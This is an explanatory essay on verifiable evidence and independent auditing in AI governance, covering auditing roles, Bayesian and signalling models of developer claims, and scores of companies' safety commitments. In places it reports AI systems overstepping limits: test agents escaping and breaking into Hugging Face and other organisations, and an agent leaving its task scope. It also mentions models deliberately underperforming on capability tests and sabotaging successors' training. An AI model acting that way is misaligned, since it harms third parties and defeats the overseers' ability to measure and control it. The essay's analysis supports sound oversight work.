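# Verifiable Evidence and Independent Verification in AI Governance

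## Developers, verifiers and the people who rely on them

Companies that build artificial intelligence make claims about safety, including what their models can and cannot do, how they tested them, and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Governments make similar claims about their own use of AI, and may one day make them to each other in treaties. Most of the people these claims concern cannot check them, because the models, test records and computers belong to the party making the claim. In AI governance, verification means that someone other than that party examines the evidence and reports whether it supports the claim.

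The field borrows heavily from financial auditing, arms control and the safety engineering of aircraft and nuclear plants. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report that gave the subject much of its vocabulary, pointed out that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, technologies and institutions that surround flying, not because of the company's publicity about safety. AI has far fewer of these safeguards, and the lack matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

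### The three roles

A company's directors publish annual accounts showing what it earned and what it owes. Shareholders must decide whether to leave their money in the company, but they cannot go through the ledgers themselves, so an auditor examines the books, bank statements and contracts and gives them an opinion. In *three party relationship*, a guide by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, the directors' side is the "responsible party", the auditor is the "practitioner" and the shareholders are the "users". In AI, the party making the claim is usually a developer and sometimes a state. The verifier is the person, body or device that checks the claim. The relying party is anyone who must act on the claim without seeing all the evidence, such as the public, a regulator, a rival company or another state.

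Several of the accountants' rules apply to AI audits too. According to ICAEW's *The five elements*, an engagement counts under their framework only if the report has at least one intended user other than the responsible party. Either the company or the users may hire the auditor, but she has to show her independence either way. She may criticise a draft of the figures, but if she writes them, she will be checking her own work. She should also decline a job if she cannot picture a typical reader, such as an investor, because she may not know which criteria to measure against.

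The rule about a typical reader is hard to apply to AI, where the reader is often "the public". An insurer wants to know how likely a costly failure is, a hospital wants to know whether the model gives wrong medical advice, and a rival developer wants to know whether the model's developer is cutting corners. One check will seldom answer all these questions, and a verifier who does not decide at the start who the report is for may check something that none of its readers need to know.

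Two parties can also fill the three roles between them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a "Prover", who wants to show that its computations followed the rules, and a "Verifier", who checks. If the United States and China signed an AI treaty and inspected each other, each state would be both verifier and relying party, and neither would have to take a third party's word. Shareholders, however, do have to trust an auditor. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, or IAASB (2021), acknowledges that an audit achieves its purpose only if the users are confident that the auditor worked to a suitable standard. Relying on a third-party verifier therefore still requires trust, though trust in the verifier may be easier to establish than trust in the claimant. The claimant and verifier can also be the same party, as when a developer tests its own model and publishes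 the score. The relying party then has to trust the claimant.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why it would not work for developers to publish everything and let relying parties judge for themselves. Companies have good grounds for keeping many of the relevant details confidential, since some would help a thief or a weapon-maker, and most readers could not interpret the details. Harack compares checking whether a child has brushed its teeth, which a parent can usually see, with checking whether a nuclear-armed state is following the rules, where information may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. He puts AI nearer to the second case.

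### Assurance, evidence, verification, evaluation, audit, certification

"Assurance" causes the most confusion. In ordinary speech, an assurance is a party's own statement that it has met a standard or kept a promise, offered without the means to check it. "We tested this model thoroughly before release" is an assurance. Accountants use the word in nearly the opposite sense. The *2009 Auditing Handbook A005 Glossary* defines an "assurance engagement" as one in which a practitioner gives a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of users other than the responsible party. The "AI assurance" industry uses the accountants' meaning, as do Brundage and colleagues (2026), whose "AI Assurance Levels" grade how much confidence an audit can support. From here on, "assurance" has its ordinary meaning, except in names such as "AI Assurance Levels".

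Verifiable evidence is information that someone other than the claimant can check, and that would probably look different if the claim were false. Verification means checking another party's claim against such evidence. For example, a developer states how much computation it used to train a model, and a verifier tries to confirm the figure. Computer scientists also use the term "formal verification" for a mathematical proof that a program or chip meets its specification. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims" (2020) distinguishes the two, because most claims about AI development can never be proved, and a verifier can usually show only that a claim is likely or unlikely.

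Evaluation is broader than verification and covers any measurement or analysis of a model, or of the organisation that runs it, whether or not anyone has made a claim. A tester who gives a model a hundred hacking exercises and records how many it solves has evaluated it. The score becomes part of a verification once someone compares it with the developer's claim that the model cannot break into a well-defended network.

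An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records and technology by a qualified party, who either confirms what the organisation has stated or judges whether it meets a standard. An audit can therefore include both verification and evaluation. Definitions differ on who the auditor may be. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues included internal audits, in which the auditors work for the company being examined. The term "frontier AI auditing", as used in 2026, covers only audits by third parties with deep access to non-public information. A developer that describes a model as "audited" may mean either kind.

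Certification, which may follow an audit, is an authorised body's declaration that a product or an organisation meets a standard. A certificate is useful to people who will never read the audit, but it leaves out most of the conditions under which the auditor's finding was true. This omission matters more for AI than for products that stay the same after certification. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or to the software around it can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

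In nuclear power and aviation, regulators often base certification on a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough. A common format separates claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help a novice make a nerve agent. Its evidence is that the model refused nearly all of a thousand test requests. The argument, which links the evidence to the claim, is that the test requests resemble what a determined novice would try. An outsider can accept all thousand results and still reject the claim, because the argument is the weak point. In this format, a claim that a developer asserts without justification is an assumption.

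### Four kinds of claim

Claims about AI differ in what it would take to settle them, and it helps to sort them into four kinds.

A developer might make a claim about what its model can do, such as that it cannot give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. A tester can refute this by clearly obtaining such help once, but repeated failures don't prove it, because the tester may have prompted the model badly or the model may have deliberately performed below its ability. Brundage and colleagues expect the second risk to grow as models improve.

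Claims about how a model behaves differ from claims about what it can do, since a model may be able to write malicious software and still refuse nearly every request for it. An example from 2020 is the claim that a system's decisions show statistical parity across demographic groups. A lending model meets this standard if it approves applicants from each group at the same rate. Testers can measure this on a sample of cases, but the model may not behave the same way in the field.

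Testing a model cannot show whether a company kept a promise about its own conduct, such as "We will assess and report any harmful societal impacts", one of the sample promises in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. The evidence is in internal reports, minutes and the memories of staff. A verifier can check every document the company hands over and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the company may have withheld one. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this the "completeness problem". The auditor must confirm that the company has disclosed all the relevant systems, training runs and decisions.

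The last kind of claim is about what computation someone ran: which program, on which data, and on how many chips. Examples include the training figure above and Harack's case of a customer who wants to know which model is answering her. Physical facts help in checking these claims, because a chip performs a finite and known number of operations per second and inspectors can count chips. An auditor who finds that a company has far more computing power than it reported using on a project has reason to ask what the rest was used for. In 2020, however, the field had no standard method of counting operations. An 8-bit operation makes different demands on hardware from a 64-bit one, so two developers could report the same total for different amounts of work.

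Brundage and colleagues observed in 2020 that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but that the general ones usually matter more to society. A parent or a minister can learn very little about a model's danger from a confirmed figure about its training. They would learn a great deal from confirmation that the model is safe to release, but that claim draws on all four kinds of claim at once. A verifier can only break it into parts, check each part and then argue from the parts to the whole, which remains a judgement however good the evidence for each part.

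### The 2020 report and its ten mechanisms

By 2019 more than 80 organisations had published principles for ethical AI. The principles were not binding, outsiders could not tell whether companies were following them, and critics had begun to talk of "ethics washing". A workshop in San Francisco addressed the problem in April 2019. A year later, 59 authors from OpenAI, Google, several universities and a number of research institutes published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They had started with trust in general and narrowed the subject to verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and argument. Their sample claims vary in precision. One is a promise to follow specified rules on the use of data. Another, "we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests", is so vague that it is hard to think of a finding that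 would refute it.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" describes four people who need to verify something about AI. A user wants to know whether a translation service keeps sensitive text private, and a regulator wants to trace the steps that led to a crash by a self-driving car. An academic wants to study large systems but lacks industry's computing resources. A developer wants to know whether competitors will follow good practice, a question that has persisted in AI policy. If she cannot check, she has to consider that her own caution may lose the market to someone less careful. The paper warns that this pressure could lead to a "race to the bottom" and suggests that verifiable claims could ease it, even between companies that do not trust each other.

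They proposed ten mechanisms, each aimed at a particular obstacle.

| Group | Mechanism | Obstacle and remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party auditing | Outsiders cannot see how a company develops AI; an independent auditor gets secure access to private information |
| Institutional | Red-team exercises | Developers overlook flaws that an attacker would find; a team plays the attacker |
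| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties | Outsiders have little incentive to look for faults; the developer pays those who report them |
| Institutional | Sharing of AI incidents | A company that reports its failures alone bears the embarrassment alone; shared channels, some of them anonymous, spread the lessons |
| Software | Audit trails | Developers keep no traceable log of how they designed, trained and ran a system; standards bodies set out what to record |
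| Software | Interpretability | Models give answers without visible reasons; researchers develop ways to explain their inner workings |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Training data and models are sensitive; special techniques limit who can see them during training and use |
| Hardware | Secure hardware for machine learning | Specialised AI chips lack the isolated zones ("secure enclaves") that some ordinary processors have; chip designers develop equivalents |
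| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | Developers count computing power in different ways; at least one laboratory accounts for a whole project in detail |
| Hardware | Computing support for academia | University researchers cannot afford to repeat industry's experiments; governments fund the computers |

Some of the mechanisms in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* produce evidence directly, as an audit trail does, while others enable people to look for it. The paper calls auditing a possible "meta-mechanism", since an auditor can also judge how well a company ran its red-team exercises. It leaves open who should do the auditing. The possibilities it lists include a public body with the power to punish, separate agencies within a government, private expert organisations, and internal auditors whose employer publishes part of the results. It insists that private auditing should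 complement government regulation, not replace it. OpenAI, where lead author Miles Brundage then worked, announced that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" cautions that tools for checking claims do not guarantee that anyone will use them, and that people harmed by a false claim may lack the power to act even after someone exposes it. For both reasons, it argues that regulation will be necessary. The first concern still applied in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues, a largely different group under the same lead author, reported that most outside assessments of AI relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers who allowed more access did so through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely saw, and they kept considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

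In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, described the break-in in a report the next month. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Anyone investigating these incidents needed records that the developers held. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September that covers internal controls and outside auditors. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the evaluators had begun by early December.

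## The difference between an assurance and evidence

Suppose a developer announces that its newest model is safe. A developer with a safe model would say this, but so would most developers with a dangerous one, since the announcement is easy to make and brings in customers. An outsider learns very little from it, even if it is true. A statement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if the claim were false. An assurance usually fails this test because the speaker would have made it either way.

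### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

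In an invented example, an outsider thinks there is a 0.70 chance that a model is safe, which gives odds of 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.33. Developers with safe models always say "safe", and developers with unsafe models say it 90% of the time. A developer's statement that its model is safe therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. It raises the outsider's odds to 2.59 and her probability to only 0.72.

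Now suppose she sees the result of a test that safe models pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and raises her probability that the model is safe from 0.70 to 0.92. A failure would have lowered it to 0.13, and that possibility is why a pass can raise it so much.

The developer can weaken this evidence through selective reporting, without faking any results. Suppose it can run five such tests in private, with independent errors, and publish only one pass. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least once. An unsafe model fails all five with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.33, so it passes at least once 67% of the time. The ratio drops to about 1.49, and her belief that the model is safe should rise only to 0.78. If nobody tells her about the other four tests, it will rise to 0.92. A developer that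 can remove passages from an outside tester's report can be selective in a similar way.

| What the outsider learns | Chance if safe | Chance if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.70 | Belief, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer says "safe" | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| The model passes the only test | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| The developer publishes one pass from five private tests | almost 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
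| The model fails the only test | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The last column shows a sceptic, who ends up less convinced than the first outsider in every row but ranks the four pieces of news in the same order. In general, as Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News*, one observation is more favourable than another for every audience that is not already certain if and only if its likelihood ratios are higher. A company's critics and admirers can therefore agree on which evidence is stronger even if they disagree about whether the model is safe.

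They do have to agree on the percentages, and with AI much of the argument is about those. The most important figure is how often an unsafe model would pass, and nobody has a set of frontier models known to be unsafe on which to measure it. The 90% for false statements is just as uncertain, and a real figure would have to come from comparing what developers have said with what later turned out to be true.

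### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it does not in itself leave the speaker better or worse off. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such talk can be informative, contrary to a common view. In its example, a firm called Rayco wants to give Sally a hard job if her ability is high and an easy one if it is low. If she would be bored in the easy job with high ability and overwhelmed in the hard job with low ability, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can simply ask about her ability. But if the hard job pays better and nobody can monitor her performance, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, so Rayco learns nothing by asking.

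A developer selling a model usually wants the public to think the model is safe, whether or not it is. The developer has more reason to be accurate when it reports a flaw in a chip to the chip's manufacturer, because it wants the right flaw fixed.

Many cases fall between these two, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the standard analysis of them. In equilibrium, an informed sender whose interests partly conflict with the receiver's divides the range of possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof, so the theorem still stands.

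A simple example shows why a developer with a reason to exaggerate can be credible only when its statements are coarse. Suppose a model's true safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. The developer wants the public's estimate to be 0.1 above the truth, but no higher, because customers would use a badly overrated model for tasks at which it fails and then blame the company. It cannot credibly report the exact number, since the public would subtract 0.1 for exaggeration and the developer would add another 0.1 to compensate. It can credibly say "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. The public takes "low" to mean 0.15 and "high" to mean 0.65, the midpoints of the two intervals. A developer whose model is at 0.2 wants the public to believe 0.3, so it says "low", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. If the developer wanted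 to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no dividing line would work and its statements would convey no information.

This may be part of why companies describe safety in such broad terms, though a company can also be vague because it does not know. *Cheap Talk* (2018), in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, lists ways to get more information from a biased expert, including consulting other experts and writing a contract with the first one.

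Theory may underestimate how honest individual people are. Farrell and Rabin cite a bargaining experiment in which participants who could talk to each other did better than the theoretical maximum for people who lie whenever it benefits them. They conclude that some people tell the truth against their own interest. It would be rash to expect the same of a company statement that has been through the legal and marketing departments.

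### Signals that cost something

A speaker whose word is not believed can sometimes convince others by taking a costly action. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when this helps. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a threshold level of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold raises a worker's wage by 1, so the less productive workers will not study to the threshold if it is above 1, and the more productive workers will if it is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore lets the employer tell the two groups apart, even though education makes nobody more productive.

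The separation depends entirely on the difference in cost. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Expense alone is therefore weak evidence. A developer that spends $50 million on a safety department shows that it has $50 million, and a careless rival could buy the same department at the same price. (The department may also make the model safer, but an outsider would need other evidence to know that.)

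A bond would be evidence of safety because it would cost an unsafe developer more than a safe one on average. Suppose a developer agrees to forfeit $100 million if its model causes a serious incident of a defined kind within a year. If the chance of such an incident is 1% for a safe model and 20% for an unsafe one, the bond costs the safe developer $1 million on average and the unsafe developer $20 million. If a reputation for safety is worth $10 million, only the safe developer will post the bond. Letting hostile outsiders test a model can work in the same way, because a safe developer loses some staff time while an unsafe one risks having its model's dangers exposed.

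*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers sellers who cannot prove how good their product is but can promise to pay if it breaks. In one of Grossman's examples, a lawyer charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. From these fees, the client can infer more easily what she might have learned from a long account of past cases. A buyer with a complete warranty does not need to know the product's quality, because she is equally well off whether or not it fails.

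For AI, this works best for modest harms. Both sides must be able to observe the event that triggers payment, and the seller must be able to pay. A company can refund a hospital for a faulty transcription service, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic that its model helped someone start.

Signals can also be wasteful. In Spence's example, an education threshold of 1.9 separates the workers no better than one of 1.1, but costs the more productive workers much more. An AI regulator that demanded ever more expensive demonstrations of good faith could cause the same waste.

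### When silence is bad news

Grossman also considers a seller who can prove any true statement at no cost but may choose to say nothing. He imagines a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may label a box "at least six apples" or leave it blank, but may not lie. A buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a blank box is empty. Once buyers think like this, the seller does best to state the exact number, so no law is needed to require it.

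Milgrom reached the same result in a model where a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman withholds nothing that matters.

The figure of 0.78 in the earlier example assumed that a developer with five passes would publish the same single result as a developer with one. Under this rule, if everyone knew that the developer had run five tests and could have published them all, an outsider should assume that the four missing results were failures. One pass and four failures would lower her estimate of the probability that the model is safe to below one in a thousand, so any developer with more passes would publish them.

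Several of the result's assumptions fail for AI. If the result held, the public could learn everything that mattered by treating silence as an admission.

Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". An outsider cannot verify the same claim from an AI company, because she does not know how many tests it ran. A missing result alarms her only if she knows it exists. She can still be suspicious in general, but she cannot tell a developer that is hiding four failures from one that ran a single test. Auditors call this the completeness problem.

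In Grossman's model, buyers also know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. AI developers often do not know what their models can do, so silence about a dangerous capability may mean only that nobody looked for it. This gives developers a reason not to look, because if the public punishes bad results more than missing ones, a company that runs fewer tests will have less to explain.

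The theorem also requires that disclosure and checking cost nothing, and Grossman says it does not hold when disclosure is costly. Disclosing some details of an AI model would help a weapon-maker or a thief. A reckless developer can cite that danger as easily as a careful one, so an outsider cannot treat silence as a sign of guilt. Checking is also costly, and some statements are too vague to check at all. Grossman's example is a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, and "our model is safe" is nearly as vague.

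Buyers must also know what to ask. Grossman concedes that a law requiring disclosure may help when a product, such as a house, can have so many possible defects that the buyer doesn't know where to begin. A general-purpose AI model has more possible defects than a house, and people keep discovering new kinds. People also disagree about which AI test results are good, whereas everyone in the apple market agrees that more apples are better. A high score at finding weaknesses in software attracts a security firm but worries a regulator, so a developer might show it to the firm and withhold it from the regulator.

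The seller in these economic models discloses because sceptical buyers would otherwise pay less. A member of the public who never bought the AI model, but would suffer if someone misused it, has no payment to withhold. Her scepticism puts pressure on the developer only if a customer, an insurer or a government acts on it.

Milgrom studied a more realistic version of his model, in which the buyer can take in only a limited number of observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable observations and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen. The buyer still knows how many observations there are. Milgrom suggested, but did not pursue, a case in which the buyer cannot verify that number. That case most resembles a developer's private testing.

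A developer can give an outsider part of the missing knowledge by listing its planned tests before running them. She can then see any gap in the published results and again treat it as bad news. The list does not show that the developer chose the right tests, or that it ran no others.

### O'Neill on trust and trustworthiness

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) distinguishes trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which the recipient may or may not have. Con artists receive trust they do not deserve, and customers of a reliable water company may still boil their water because they distrust it. O'Neill thinks polls reporting a "crisis of trust" show little about whether institutions have become less trustworthy. They may not even show that people trust less, since those who say they distrust the police still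 call them when they expect trouble. Similarly, a survey showing more public confidence in an AI company would provide no evidence about its models. She thinks people need to place trust well, which requires evidence about who deserves it.

O'Neill doubts that more disclosure and accountability will supply this evidence. In the two decades before her lectures, British schools, hospitals and universities had faced more and more targets, audits and league tables, while reports of mistrust had increased. She argues that officials choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure, and that institutions then work to improve their scores on them. A school has reason to pick the exam board with the easier papers even if the syllabus is worse, and a hospital has reason to favour whichever procedures shorten its waiting list fastest.

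The observation about rising mistrust is the weaker part of her case, because it relies on polls she distrusts and two trends can coincide without one causing the other. She does present it, though, as judging the accountability reforms by their own standard. The argument about indicators is stronger, and likelihood ratios help to explain it. At first, a good school is much more likely than a bad one to have high exam results. Once bad schools learn to pick easier papers, they get high results too, and the ratio moves towards 1. A published AI test can lose its value in the same way if developers train their models to pass it.

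Disclosing too much can do similar damage. Grossman warned that sellers facing a very broad disclosure law will disclose an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, to protect themselves from lawsuits. Buyers then struggle to interpret it, and the disclosures may no longer reveal product quality.

O'Neill's objection applies to disclosures that trustworthy and untrustworthy institutions would both make, but not to a test that an unsafe model would probably fail. Even with such a test, the public still has to trust somebody. O'Neill raises this problem with auditors who scrutinise accounts, asking "but are they trustworthy?" In *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, the non-profit Partnership on AI applies the point to the outside experts who assess AI systems, and recommends competence standards, public registers of members and disciplinary procedures for them.

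Evidence moves trust to a different party or method but never removes it, so the gain depends on which party or method must now be trusted. The earlier test raised belief from 0.70 to 0.92. If there is a one in ten chance that the tester is controlled by the developer and would report a pass regardless of the result, a reported pass raises belief only to 0.89. If the chance is one in two, it raises belief to 0.79, little more than the selectively published result did.

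O'Neill says that people who have guarantees or proofs do not need to trust. That is true only for someone who can follow the proof, and only about the statement proved. Everyone else has to trust the mathematicians or the checking software, and also someone's judgment that the statement proved is the one that matters.

### When a bare promise is enough

People accept unverified promises all the time, often sensibly. Sally's word was good enough when she and Rayco wanted the same outcome. Where interests conflict, there can still be some reason to trust a promise if breaking it would harm the speaker enough.

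One such cost is the loss of future business. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) proposed a model of this, which *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises. Sellers expect future prices to exceed the cost of producing one more unit, and they keep quality high so as not to lose those profits. Suppose a developer could save $30 million by skipping tests it had promised to run, but would lose future business worth $90 million if its customers found out and left. The developer would keep its promise if discovery were certain, but would do better to break it if the chance of discovery were below one in three.

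A company's reputation gives it the most reason to keep a promise when customers would soon notice a breach. A developer that promises its service will be available 99.9% of the time needs no inspector, because customers notice when it stops working. But they would not notice skipped tests for dangerous capabilities until something went wrong, and perhaps not even then. A company also has less reason to protect its reputation if it is about to run out of money, or if it believes its next model will put it permanently ahead of its rivals.

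The law can add a penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts two traditional kinds of model, one in which people can withhold information but not lie and another in which they can lie without penalty, and analyses what happens when lying is possible but penalised. In the invented example, if fear of prosecution cut the share of unsafe developers who say "safe" from 90% to 30%, the statement alone would raise belief from 0.70 to 0.89, nearly as far as the test did.

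For liability to have this effect, the statement must be precise enough for a court to find it false, such as "we ran these twelve tests before release" rather than "we take safety seriously." The penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, must exceed what the company would gain by lying. Someone must also be able to establish later what the company knew when it made the statement, which will be difficult if it kept no records or was free to delete them. Even then, a law that punishes only deliberate falsehood will do little about a developer that mistakenly believes its model is safe.

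## How developers' own statements have held up

Nobody has measured how often AI developers' statements about safety are false. Researchers have scored companies on whether the companies can show they kept particular promises, and since 2025 outsiders have checked a few detailed claims against internal records. A series of incidents in 2026 showed that a failure can go unnoticed for a long time by the people it affects.

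### Scores against public promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed over the following year. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders attack their models in search of flaws, to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect the model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. On average, the companies satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had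 signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done the work and kept quiet about it, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, for example, but a company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. (The paper gives the average score on this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored full marks.)

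The scores can also overstate a company's compliance. A company could earn a point with a document describing good practice, and nobody checked whether it followed that practice. Companies that produce no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated ones. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The true rate of compliance could therefore be above or below 53%.

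The next large set of promises was easier to check. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, found that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment by the February 2025 deadline. It gave six of them an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic. Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories have none, including all three from China.

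Many of the published frameworks commit their companies to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the use of older industries' standards may explain only part of the low scores. Most of the companies say that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", which are commitments that would be hard to break. The study did not examine what the companies did in practice.

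The Foundation Model Transparency Index regularly scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, testing and users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added new companies. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computation it had used in training, but did not in 2025. No company disclosed enough about how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders could not tell how much of a good test result came from training on the questions.

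For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded the conduct of nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On plans for preventing a catastrophe from very advanced AI, the best grade was a D+. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and some of the graders run their own advocacy groups, so a company might fairly complain that the panel was strict. But strictness would affect all the grades, so it matters less when comparing companies.

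| Company | White House indicators satisfied (evidence to end of 2024) | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | −14 | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | −5 | C+ |
| Google | 77% | −6 | C |
| Meta | 67% | −29 | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | −2 | not graded |
| Mistral | did not sign | −37 | F |

All these studies rely mainly on what companies choose to publish, so they are better at showing which companies give outsiders something to check than which companies are safe. OpenAI came top of the White House study, and the Future of Life Institute also ranked it first for risk assessment, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Less than six weeks after that date, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company. OpenAI may still have deserved to rank above its competitors, but readers could not have predicted the break-in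 from its ranking.

### Promises that companies rewrote

Compliance studies can miss a company that changes a promise before having to keep it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, used to contain a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development.

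There is a serious argument for such a condition. If one careful developer stops while its rivals carry on, the technology arrives at about the same time, and the companies that build it are less careful on average. The developer that stops may also lose the staff and income that its safety research depends on.

The old pledge mattered most when competition was close. A company with a comfortable lead can pause with little risk to its position, so a promise to pause only in that case is weak evidence of how it would behave under pressure. A competitor that was willing to hold back as long as Anthropic did now has less reason to expect that Anthropic will. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a lead is "significant", because that depends on what several companies have built in private.

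Anthropic may have meant the pledge when it made it and dropped it only after changing its mind, but anyone who had planned around the pledge was mistaken either way. Anthropic did at least make the change in a published document, and the new policy requires it to publish regular Risk Reports, which give outsiders detailed arguments to examine. The Future of Life Institute still recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

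The institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause, and one of their complaints was about "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place. Stelling and colleagues had noticed the same tendency in 2025, and pointed out that when a company publishes a revised framework without listing the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggle to tell whether it has learned something or merely lowered its standards.

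Companies sometimes show restraint even when no pledge requires it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* appeared alongside news that OpenAI would not release its next Astra model because the agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. A decision like this is better evidence of caution than a promise because it costs the company sales, but outsiders can learn less from it about what the company will do next time.

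### Two claims that METR checked

In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning that they were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, corrupt the training data of its successors. METR, an outside group, examined the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own staff, sample data from earlier tests and internal evidence about the model's abilities. It also answered a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. METR agreed that the risk was low.

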